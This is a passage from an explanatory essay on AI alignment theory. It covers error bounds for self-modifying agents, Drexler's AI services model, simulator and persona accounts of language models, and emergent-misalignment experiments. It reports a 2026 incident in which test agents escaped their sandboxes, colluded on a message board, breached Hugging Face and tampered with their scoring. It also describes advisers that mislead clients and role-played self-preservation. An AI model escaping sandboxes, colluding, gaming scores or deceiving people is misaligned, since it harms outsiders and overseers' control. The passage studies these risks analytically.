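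loss at step t ≤ the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, an agent can gain at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The worst-case loss starts at 0.01, grows to about 0.09 at step 22 and 0.93 at step 44, and reaches the full 10 at step 67.

Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons at each step, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. It starts a series of policies that press the right button up to step 66 and the wrong one from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the loss is 10 counted from step 67, but only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, counted from step 1, which is within the permitted 0.01. The permitted error grows by about 11% with each step. The loss can become this large without the agent making a new mistake each time it rewrites itself, because discounting gives distant losses little weight at the start.

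If people discounted the future exactly as the agent does, their loss would be small, at most 0.01. The problem arises if designers care about step 67 as much as step 1 but made the agent discount the future for convenience, perhaps because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

An agent that cannot rewrite itself and always chooses within 0.01 of the best option will still do so at step 67. A self-modifying agent may not, because it can replace its decision procedure with one that makes larger errors. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, which require the fixed agent to choose well in every situation but the self-modifying agent to do so only at the start. Without the stricter requirement, a fixed program could also switch buttons at step 67.

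Some failures can come much sooner than the average suggests. Suppose the agent's first observation is a rare one with probability 0.001, and it installs a policy that does everything wrong after that observation. It then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 with probability 0.001, an expected loss of 0.009, which is again within the limit. (Tětek and colleagues attach the bad behaviour to the common observation, which would exceed the limit, but the example works with the two swapped.)

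### Slightly wrong knowledge

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. Suppose the agent's utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, and these errors total at most 0.1 over a discounted future. The agent may overrate its chosen policy by up to 0.1 and underrate the best one by up to 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, and the agent values both at 0.99, it may take the worse one every time.

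Wrong beliefs do more damage, because errors build up over a forecast. If the probabilities for the next observation are off by up to 0.01, a forecast t steps ahead may be off by 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is almost 10% after ten steps. Suppose a machine yields 1 per step until it breaks. It never breaks if the agent is careful, but has a 2% chance of breaking at each step if the agent is careless. An agent that believes the risk is 1% either way may be careless every time, for an expected total of about 8.5 instead of 10. The general bound on the loss is about 1.65.

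An agent may also discount the future too heavily. Suppose the correct factor is 0.9 but the agent uses 0.89, and it can choose either full utility for six steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for six steps and full utility afterwards. The early option is worth 4.57 and the late one 4.52 by the agent's own factor, so it takes the early one. They are worth 4.69 and 5.31 by the correct factor, so the agent loses 0.63. The worst-case loss is about 0.69. In the table's formula for this error, c is the correct factor and k is the number of steps after which the agent counts utility at half its value, here about 5.9.

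| Source of error | Bound on the loss | Step 1 | Step 22 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, up to 0.01 below the best | smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 |
| Utility function, off by 0.01 | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs, off by 0.01 | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 | about (2cᵏ − 1)/(1 − c) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

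Errors of knowledge do not grow, because the theorem on goal preservation still applies to an agent with slightly wrong knowledge. The agent judges every possible successor by its own mistaken utility function, beliefs and discount factor, and rejects any that would do worse by them. Its successors may repeat its mistakes but will not add to them. An error of choice, however, can affect which successor the agent chooses. If an agent has all four errors, its loss is at most the sum of the four bounds.

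### Nearly ideal agents as reference agents

A nearly ideal agent therefore need not behave nearly ideally. Even if we knew that a future system would be within a tenth of a per cent of perfect, we could not conclude from that alone that it would keep its goals. The limit that matters most also changes over time. At step 1, wrong beliefs can do 165 times as much damage as bad choices, but by step 67 bad choices can do the most damage.

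Making the agent more capable by reducing its error of choice ten-thousandfold, from 0.01 to one millionth, only postpones total loss from step 67 to step 154. A more patient agent is safer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error that is a thousandth of the maximum, as 0.01 was in the first case, total loss comes at step 689.

These bounds describe worst cases, not likely behaviour. An agent with a margin of 0.01 may pick a ruinous successor or a perfect one, just as a satisficer may or may not build a maximiser. A forecast would need the probability of each error. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents with random errors, such as the agent that gives up utility to get information. That agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but this might not help much here, since a failure at step 67 looks minor from step 1.

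Both analyses let the agent install almost any policy at any time. This assumption strengthens the result about perfect agents, because an agent that behaves well with every option open will also behave well with fewer, but it weakens the result about imperfect agents, since a real system might be unable to make the ruinous change. Tětek and colleagues reply that a system in a complex environment may eventually gain almost unlimited control over itself, for instance by influencing its operators.

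### Work that relaxes the restrictions

No human can correct the agents in these models. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds an off switch and gives the agent five separate utility functions, listed here from most to least heavily weighted: waiting for human permission, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. No gain on the task can make up for ignoring the human. If ignoring the human lowers utility by at least 2, an agent whose expected utility is within 0.01 of the best possible ignores the human with probability at most 0.01/2, or 0.5%.

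This one-step argument does not cover violations far in the future, which count for little after discounting. Nayebi also states a theorem for agents that act over many steps and create successors. It limits the probability of a violation if training teaches the five functions accurately enough. But if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the agent will ever break the rules.

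Another safeguard is to test each new version before accepting it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if the proposed changes may refer to the test, no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A limited test of a finite number of proposals can be exact only about the score it measures, which can rise in every round while true performance falls. The agent with the two buttons would pass any test shorter than 67 steps.

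The assumption of a sharp line between agent and world is harder to remove. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead models the agent as a small machine that the environment simulates, so the agent always has less capacity than its surroundings. Without a clear boundary, it is difficult to define which changes count as self-modification. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that covers both analyses, treats it as an open question how such guarantees would persist in systems built on language models.

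Experiments are only loosely comparable to the theory. *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes a program that used a language model to rewrite its own code. In 100 trials on maths problems, its performance dropped temporarily in 92, but only 14 ended with a worse result than at the start. The program could return to an earlier version when its results got worse, an option the theory does not include.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports that two language models became much less safe after repeated training on their own answers. The researchers started with 20 harmful requests that both models handled safely. They added the word "Excellent" to the requests and repeatedly trained each model to answer the original requests as it had answered the extended ones. On 440 other unsafe questions, the share that the models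 complied with rose from 26% to 94% for one and from 31% to 97% for the other. The 94% and 97% are peak values, from the training round with the highest scores. The models did as well as before on maths and on following instructions, so a test of ability would have missed the change. However, the researchers chose the training procedure, so the experiment shows that small changes can accumulate, but not that an agent would choose to make them.

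### AI systems that help to build their successors

In November 2026, Conitzer wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI already seems to speed up the creation of new models a great deal, although humans must still do some of the steps. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. The system trained one from a single prompt and tested improvements when he asked. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, as expected with so little computing power. The trial shows that AI can carry out many of the steps, but not that it can design a better successor alone.

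People may review every update to a system, or they may let it improve itself and decide only whether to release the result. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system of the second kind. It finds its own errors and retrains automatically, but each new version must pass an evaluation before it reaches customers. A fully closed loop would run without human intervention.

Conitzer doubts that human approval will remain meaningful. A judge deciding on bail may hesitate to overrule a program that labels the defendant "high-risk", even though the program is simple and the judge is experienced. Engineers would probably find it even harder to reject a successor when a system much cleverer than they are argues that the successor is safe.

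## AI as a collection of limited services

The models above all describe single systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that highly capable AI is more likely to take the form of many services, each using limited resources and time to do a limited task for a client. He called this comprehensive AI services.

His standard example is a translation program, which takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. A better program might have learned a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, because these help with difficult books, but its task would still end when it returned the translation.

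No fixed set of services could do everything people want, so the set has to include services that build new ones. If a hospital wants a program that reads X-rays, one service asks the doctors what they need, and others propose designs, train the program, test it and monitor it in use. At the 2018 EA Global conference, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in his model serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". He avoided the latter term because people take it to mean an agent. In his model, agents are one kind of product that the services can build.

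In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler reaches the same conclusion through a chain of questions. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks. AI automates tasks, so it will increasingly automate the research that produces AI, and progress will speed up. One program can build a better one, as engineers do now, so this doesn't require any program to rewrite itself.

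The slides call the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". Drexler thought AI development already worked this way and would continue to, and he also thought developers would be safer if they kept to it.

### Why Drexler rejected the single agent

Drexler thought that people had modelled the ideal agent on themselves, largely without noticing. Decision theorists developed it as an idealised human decision-maker. Even without human values and feelings, it is still an individual that lives continuously, learns from its own experience and has plans for the world. Animals evolved these features because they had to survive, but engineers can leave them out of AI systems.

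A human expert learns and works with the same brain, but developers can leave a released program unchanged while they train its replacement elsewhere. They can also pool experience from many copies of the program. A car that drives for one hour a day needs 1,000 days to collect 1,000 hours of experience, while a fleet of 1,000 such cars collects it in a day, so cars that each learned alone could not compete.

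The theorem behind the ideal agent doesn't rule out a world of services either. A program that acts only once cannot have inconsistent preferences, so it satisfies the axioms trivially. A group of rational agents need not maximise anything, as when a company board's majority votes run in a cycle. And a client who distrusts one service can ask its competitor, which would be pointless if the two were one agent.

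Drexler also questioned the order of events in stories where an AI improves itself until it can take over. In these stories the AI becomes very good at AI research before it becomes very good at strategy and deception. Its developers would therefore have an excellent automated researcher before they faced a dangerous agent. He expected them to use it to speed up their ordinary work, which would give them most of what they wanted without confining the whole process to one opaque system.

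On this view, instrumental convergence applies mainly to agents with open-ended goals about the future. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler pointed out that, if so, a very intelligent system can have a very small goal. For example, if a service has 48 hours to design an aircraft wing, taking over another company's computers could not improve the wing in time if the takeover would take three days.

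This argument depends on the details of the task. If the takeover needed only an hour and the service lost no points for it, more computers might well produce a better wing. A deadline doesn't rule out harmful means that are fast enough to meet it. Drexler's condition is stricter than a deadline, because he expected strong optimisation to make systems safer when the score also penalises resource use and unintended effects on people. Under such a score, a translation program that spent computing time on vehicle routes would score lower than one that didn't. He thought these conditions were natural for AI services, which is an empirical claim about how developers write their scores.

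He therefore predicted that powerful services would arrive before powerful general agents. People would hand over decisions that need great speed, such as financial trading, but keep control of strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. He still saw risks. Criminals could use the services, companies could sell harmful products that people find hard to resist, and ordinary AI risks might arrive sooner than expected. He also thought somebody would probably build a general agent unless others prevented it, but he hoped that people would by then have powerful services to defend themselves.

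### How services might develop a drug

In an example from the MIRI researcher Nate Soares, someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and nothing in the instruction stops it from stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler applied the model to this example, replying that medical research consists of many different jobs and that it is hard to see how developers would come to train one system on all of them as a single task.

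Here is how such a division might look for a malaria drug. The limits are illustrative.

| Step | Knowledge | Resources | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the parasite | Published biology | Two days of computing | Returns a ranked list to scientists |
| Design molecules | Chemistry and the target's structure | A fixed computing budget | Returns 100 designs |
| Criticise the designs | Toxicology, but not which system made each design | One hour per design | Can reject a design but not change it |
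| Test in the laboratory | Approved procedures | Materials for 20 compounds | Runs only the listed tests |
| Plan a trial | Test results, medicine and law | One week | Drafts options with their costs and risks |
| Run the trial | Patients' records, with consent | A budget set by the sponsor | Doctors and regulators decide |

The design service might find that a larger computer would help, but it has no way to order one, and its task ends when it returns 100 designs. The service that criticises the designs has a different job and gains nothing by approving them. The law requires human approval at the later steps, so needing that approval doesn't put this arrangement at a disadvantage against a single agent that also obeys the law.

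The hard part is connecting the steps. Someone has to decide whether to abandon a target after a failed test, and whether to spend the budget on malaria or tuberculosis. These decisions require broad knowledge and planning over several years. Drexler would divide this work too, with one service comparing proposals, another predicting which plans people would object to, and humans choosing. If the company finds this slow and lets the project-management service choose, something like a general agent will be in charge of all the limited services.

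### Limiting what a system knows

Developers can also limit a system by leaving information out of its training. Drexler noted that information absent from a system's inputs will be absent from its outputs, apart from what the system can infer. For example, nobody could infer the text of an encyclopedia article from physics data that contained no language. Researchers can apply this limit without understanding a neural network's internal workings, because they control its inputs. They can also restrict the network's size, or restart it from a saved copy so that it keeps no memories between tasks.

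An extreme version would be an AI that is highly capable in one science but knows nothing about people. If its training data contained molecules and reactions but no human language, it could not write a persuasive message or plan a fraud. Some safety researchers would like to use such a system on the most dangerous problems, but suspect that current methods cannot easily produce very strong reasoning in one field without general reasoning ability. A sufficiently intelligent system might also infer a lot from limited data. Drexler replied that a system able to infer the existence of other AI systems could also infer that some of them were meant to catch it.

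He also described how developers might extract a safe learner from a system they don't trust. They would have the system produce programs that can learn a wide range of tasks, then keep the shortest. Suppose one program takes up 50 megabytes, and another takes up 55 because it also contains facts about its developers. If both learn equally well, the developers would keep the shorter one, which lacks those facts. But the same procedure would keep the facts if they helped the program learn.

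Whether such a limited system is useful depends on the job. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists greatly without any information about politics. A system with knowledge only of chemistry could design a malaria drug, but could not ask a doctor what she needed or foresee that patients would stop taking a pill that made them sick. Translation would suffer even more, since a good translator has to understand jokes, insults and motives. Drexler therefore did not want to limit knowledge in every system. He thought that training could keep a system to its task even if it had knowledge of almost everything, though this gives up the assurance of a system that is unable to do harm.

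In early 2025, proponents of what they call bounded AI made a more general case on an online forum. They want systems that are strong enough in one field to deliver much of the benefit people expect from superintelligence, too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe, and easy to stop. Developers would have to limit a system's effects within its field and, more strictly, outside it. This is hardest where the useful abilities are also the dangerous ones. For example, a service that screens drugs has to identify poisonous molecules, and that ability could also help a poisoner. The proponents would not use bounded AI to automate safety research as a whole, because people understand that field too poorly to set the limits.

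Their main evidence that this is feasible was that an AI system can have some abilities without others. One reasoning model of the time answered doctoral-level science questions but could not reliably play noughts and crosses. Such gaps support the proposal only weakly, because nobody designed them and newer models may not have them. AlphaFold is better evidence, because its developers built it for one purpose and it can't do much else. A critic objected that limiting one company's systems doesn't stop another company from building unlimited ones, a problem that no technical result would solve.

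### Do tools become agents?

A similar debate had begun in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, suggested that advanced AI might be a tool, like a much more powerful Google Maps. It would calculate and recommend, and humans would act. Critics, including Yudkowsky and the writer Gwern Branwen, raised many objections. One of the main objections is that agency is useful, so users, developers and perhaps the systems themselves have reasons to turn tools into agents.

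The pressure from users is easy to see in programming. Suppose fixing a fault takes 200 steps and a program needs ten seconds for each. Working alone, it finishes in about 33 minutes. If a person also spends a minute approving each step, the job takes almost four hours. Drexler argued that oversight is part of getting what you want and that strategic choices rarely need great speed. That is convincing for a decision such as whether to run a drug trial. But most of the 200 steps are small decisions that he expected people to hand over, so his argument implies that programmers will use agents.

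Some clients also want to hand over the whole job and have no further involvement. One critic of Drexler's model accepted that services could do all the productive work in an economy, but noted that many people would pay a great deal for an agent that earns them money. Drexler had named money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem. His claim that general agents offer no compelling value is plausible for society as a whole, but some willing buyers are enough to create a market for them.

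Another argument for a single system is that it may perform better. If a project passes through five services and each of the four handovers loses 10% of the relevant information, only about 66% reaches the last service. A system that does all the steps itself has no handovers. Drexler replied that services can share internal representations and that specialists learn their subjects in more depth. A driving system trained on roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, whereas a separate model of human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds. But one large model can train on both roads and playgrounds, so the example doesn't show that the parts have to be separate.

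In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important but remained sceptical about many of the conclusions.

Services can also combine into an agent without anyone intending it. For example, a planning service might run once each morning, read yesterday's notes, plan one day's work, write new notes and stop. Every run is short and limited, but if the notes include the goal "make this company the market leader", the runs together pursue that goal for years. Drexler agreed that there is no sharp line between services and agents, and asked for research into the conditions under which agent-like behaviour emerges. The planning example suggests that developers have to limit what passes between runs as well as the runs themselves.

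Even a tool that only gives advice can act through the person it advises. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it, but there is only a 50% chance that she will. Plan B is worth 8 and has a 90% chance. An adviser scored on results gets 5 on average for A and 7.2 for B. If it exaggerated the merits of A until she was 90% likely to accept, it would get 9, so it has a reason to mislead her. Drexler proposed scoring the adviser on

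E(result | the client follows the advice)

The score is 10 for A and 8 for B regardless of how likely she is to agree, so exaggerating does not raise it. This solution depends on the developer choosing that score. Drexler warned that if advisers compete for customers, the most popular may be the most seductive.

### Services and agents in use

In 2023, four years after the report, Drexler reviewed his forecast. He thought the overall model fitted the facts quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes it easier to specialise, since developers can adapt one model to a task with some extra training or just a written instruction.

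He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that packing every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated. General agents now looked easier to build, and he thought people would probably build them. A language model could also play the part of a dangerous agent if asked to. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than an organised group of systems with limited roles.

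Systems of 2025 and 2026 include clear examples of both kinds. Protein predictors and translation programs are services in Drexler's sense, and the self-retraining customer-service system described earlier mostly is too. Coding agents, by contrast, take a goal, choose their own steps, run commands and look at the results, often for hours. Conitzer asked an AI system to train a language model, and it did so from a single prompt. Drexler had expected a chain of separate research services to do this work.

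The same language model can be a service or something much more like an agent, depending on how it is used. If it receives one sentence and returns a translation, it is a service. If a developer gives it a memory, access to a computer and a goal that will take all day, it is much more like an agent. The number of services in use is a poor guide to how hard it would be to build an agent, because the model is the most difficult component and it already exists. Drexler was right that a general capability can be used for bounded work, but wrong to expect that efficiency would remove a system's other abilities, because training one broad model and using it for everything turned out to be cheaper.

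### Did a bounded task keep behaviour bounded?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to be taking a computer-security test in its own isolated computing environment. The test was a bounded task, with set problems and a score at the end, so the incident is a good check on Drexler's expectation that bounded tasks lead to bounded behaviour.

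METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the wider episode. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

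Giving the agents a bounded task clearly did not keep their behaviour bounded. If they were pursuing a high score, tampering with the scoring was part of the task, so Drexler's expectation that a well-optimised system would have no time for anything except its task did not rule it out. They had enough time to tamper, and the scoring apparently did not penalise harm to outsiders enough to deter them. Under these conditions, the service designing a wing would have taken over another company's computers.

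The incident also bears on Drexler's more specific claim that developers can easily prevent AI systems from colluding. He argued that collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, when it can succeed without all of them, and when they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. He recommended using many different systems with opposing jobs, no memory of earlier rounds and little knowledge of one another. The OpenAI test had many agents, but they were all taking the same kind of test. Separate sandboxes were meant to keep them apart but failed, and the message board let them see each other's work and build on it for days. The incident therefore counts against his view that developers would naturally adopt the right arrangement for practical reasons, but it does not refute his claim that such an arrangement would prevent collusion.

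We can't infer from one incident in a test of hacking skills how often ordinary services overstep their limits. An agent trained to break into computer systems is more likely than a translation program to escape the one it runs on. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and critics have objected to the company's restrictive terms of access.

At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without it. Drexler expected a single dissenter to stop collusion only if the plan needed everyone's cooperation. His design gives that power to independent critics, any one of which can expose a bad proposal, but the agent that refused did not have this role in the test.

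## Language models as predictors and role-players

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on language models, which are first trained to predict text. Predicting text doesn't require a goal in the world, so several researchers have argued that forecasts about these systems should start by treating them as predictors that can imitate many characters, rather than as single agents with goals. How well this works depends on how much of the predictor remains after later training.

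### How a predictor learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and score it at each token:

loss = −ln P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Training then adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Suppose 70% of the documents that begin in a certain way continue with "yes" and 30% with "no". The model's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives exactly those probabilities. If it gave "yes" a probability of 99%, the average loss would be 1.39. A maximiser that had to bet on one word would choose "yes" every time.

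To write text, a program draws a token at random from the model's distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In pre-training, by contrast, the next token comes from the document whatever the model predicted, so training never favours a prediction for its effects. For example, a detective story might be easier to predict if the butler confessed early, but the model can't reduce its loss by predicting an early confession, because someone has already written the rest of the story.

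The essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022 by a researcher writing as janus, argues that pre-training gives no reason to expect a language model to make text more predictable, improve itself or resist being switched off, as we should expect of an agent that wanted to predict well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls such a predictor myopic, because it makes each prediction as good as possible without trying to make later ones easier. It would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, though it might predict the words of an agent that would.

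The argument concerns what training rewards, but networks other than a plain predictor could have the same loss on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues list several, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent whose goal is accurate prediction in the long run, and a deceptive agent whose goal is power. They consider a plain predictor more likely because prediction is such a simple objective, but they would want to check by examining the network's internals.

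### A simulator and its characters

A predictor without goals can still produce text that reads as if someone with goals wrote it. To continue a politician's speech, a model has to predict what the politician wants. *Simulators* compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern people as well as rocks but have no goals themselves. The essay calls the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. An agent is usually pictured as a policy with its own goal, whereas a simulator is a single policy that produces many characters with conflicting goals and will write a villain's defeat as readily as his victory.

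A predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. If the prompt is the record of a chess game between two beginners, a good predictor makes beginners' mistakes, and a better predictor makes more realistic ones. A maximiser that wanted to win would instead play better as it became more capable. The simulator account also predicts that a character's goal may disappear when the scene changes, and that the network will do nothing to preserve that goal.

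The skill needed to predict human text is not obviously limited to human ability. A person can multiply 181 by 457 and write down 82,717 followed by its prime factors, but a model that reads the line from left to right has to factorise the number to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky has used this kind of example to argue that perfect prediction of human text would take far more than human intelligence.

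The account's weakness is that it can fit any behaviour after the fact. We can say that a model is simulating a good character when it behaves well and a bad one when it behaves badly. Unless we can tell in advance which character to expect, this explains no more than the utility function of Shah's twitching robot. Later versions of the idea differ mainly in how they try to predict the character.

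### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats the conversation so far as the source of the character a model plays. A developer puts a description of a helpful assistant before the user's first message, and the model continues the text in that role. The conversation then adds to the description and may override it. A user who writes like someone in a love triangle may get replies in the voice of a rejected lover, as some early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot did.

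The model is more like an improvising actor than one who has studied a part. Suppose it plays twenty questions and agrees to think of an object. A person would choose one and stick to it, whereas the model only has to give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the model's character is unsettled in the same way, with many candidates still possible at each point. They also note that the object can easily be fixed by letting the model write it down in hidden notes. Current models that reason privately before they answer can do that, so their characters may be more settled.

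The account offers a way to distinguish kinds of falsehood. When a user regenerates an answer, it will vary a lot if the model is making something up, but stay the same if the character holds a false belief. For example, a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champion. A deceptive character will change its story according to what each listener knows. A dishonest car dealer will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A user could expose the lie by playing both buyers.

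The role-play view also predicts self-preservation, but for a different reason from instrumental convergence. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want to live and fictional computers that kill to avoid being switched off. A maximiser protects whatever helps it reach its goal, whereas a role-played character might protect its servers, the present conversation or a saved copy of itself, depending on what the conversation has suggested it is. If the model can send email or move money, the harm is the same whether or not it is playing a part.

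### Prompts as evidence about the world

Hubinger and colleagues think predicting one author at a time isn't enough, because what people write depends on their surroundings. On their account, a language model represents both the world and the process by which text from the world enters its training data, which they compare to a camera. A prompt provides what the camera has seen, and the model infers what kind of world would produce it.

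They propose to use this by asking for text that useful people would write. In one trial, they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it replied that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution but did not contain one. They tried each prompt only once, but the change is what we would expect if the model predicts text based on who is likely to have written it.

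The danger is that the likeliest author may not be human. Suppose the model thinks that the chance of a human team having solved the problem this year is one in a million, and the chance of a secret AI system having written a convincing paper about it is three in a million. Given that the paper exists, the probability that the AI wrote it is

3/(3 + 1) = 75%

If a language model predicts that an advanced AI wrote the text, it will mostly write what such an AI would write, including anything the AI would do to mislead its readers. The model might still predict a human author when asked for work slightly better than people usually produce, but it will predict an AI author when asked for work far beyond human ability. This shift does not follow from the maximiser model. Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking training documents with their dates and web addresses, so that users can specify a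 source more precisely. They also suggest asking for human work from a world without advanced AI.

Asking a language model about the future is harder still. An older OpenAI model often judged newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 to be fake, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. It judged evidence poorly, so predictions that assume ideal inference may fail for weak models.

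### The assistant as a persona

Today's assistants go through post-training, in which developers adjust a pre-trained model to answer users in the way they prefer. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic argue that this stage mostly selects one of the characters the model can already portray, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. They present this account as a descriptive model and say others had the idea before them.

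It makes predictions about training as well as about conversation. When developers train a model to answer x with y, we should ask what sort of character would say y in reply to x, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is well-meaning and 1% sure that it is malicious. A well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in code without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability of malice is

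(0.01 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After two, it is 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but Marks and colleagues expect it to shift the probability in the same direction.

This explains some odd results. After training on archaic names for birds, a model gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. When the Anthropic researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paper clips. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paper clips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them.

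### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some of these answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

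In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The persona account predicts both results, because neither kind of example suggests a malicious author. Other researchers have since turned the second control into a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompt to request the bad behaviour openly.

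The model looks more like a film villain than a competent maximiser, although a clumsy maximiser is harder to rule out. A goal of harming users, learned in training, would explain the insecure code and bad advice. But a competent agent with that goal would be unlikely to announce that it wanted to take over the world, or to behave normally in four answers out of five.

Researchers have also looked for a villainous persona in the network's internal activity. They use sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the model behave worse, and reducing it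 made the model behave better.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Increasing single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%, and adjusting features in the misaligned models brought their rates back to nearly normal. The researchers also searched a million web pages for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. The interventions show that such features can cause misaligned behaviour, though fine-tuning may also work in other ways. Levine describes this kind of steering as often brittle and unreliable.

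### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. On this account, the model drifts back towards its state before that training and need not have adopted a villainous persona. The control experiments count against a simple version of this account, because fine-tuning on secure code is also narrow but did not produce the same misalignment.

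*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested the two accounts on Qwen2.5 by measuring how far each fine-tuned version had moved away from its safety training and how far it had moved towards a misaligned persona. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.04 or 0.06 depending on the frame of reference. Versions with all their weights fine-tuned lost as much of their safety training as any, yet showed almost no emergent misalignment, so that loss isn't enough to cause it.

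The same result is hard to explain on the persona account. Misalignment appeared when training adjusted only a small set of added weights, but not when it changed the whole network. If fine-tuning only revised the model's estimate of what sort of author would write the training examples, the training method shouldn't matter so much. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends the idea that fine-tuning revises this estimate, but notes that some of the published evidence for persona accounts is only correlational, and that two competing accounts don't involve personas.

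The persona may also be less coherent than the name implies. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad behaviour, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. A deceptive persona would also claim to be aligned, so the finding doesn't refute the persona account, but the account didn't predict which kinds of training would produce which self-description.

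*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. When the misaligned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered repeated questions less consistently. In one large model, the internal differences between characters also varied along fewer dimensions. If this is right, the model has partly lost its ability to play different characters, as well as taking on a worse one. Overall, the persona account has predicted the direction of these changes better than erosion has, but it doesn't yet predict when they will occur or how large they will be.

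### What reinforcement learning changes

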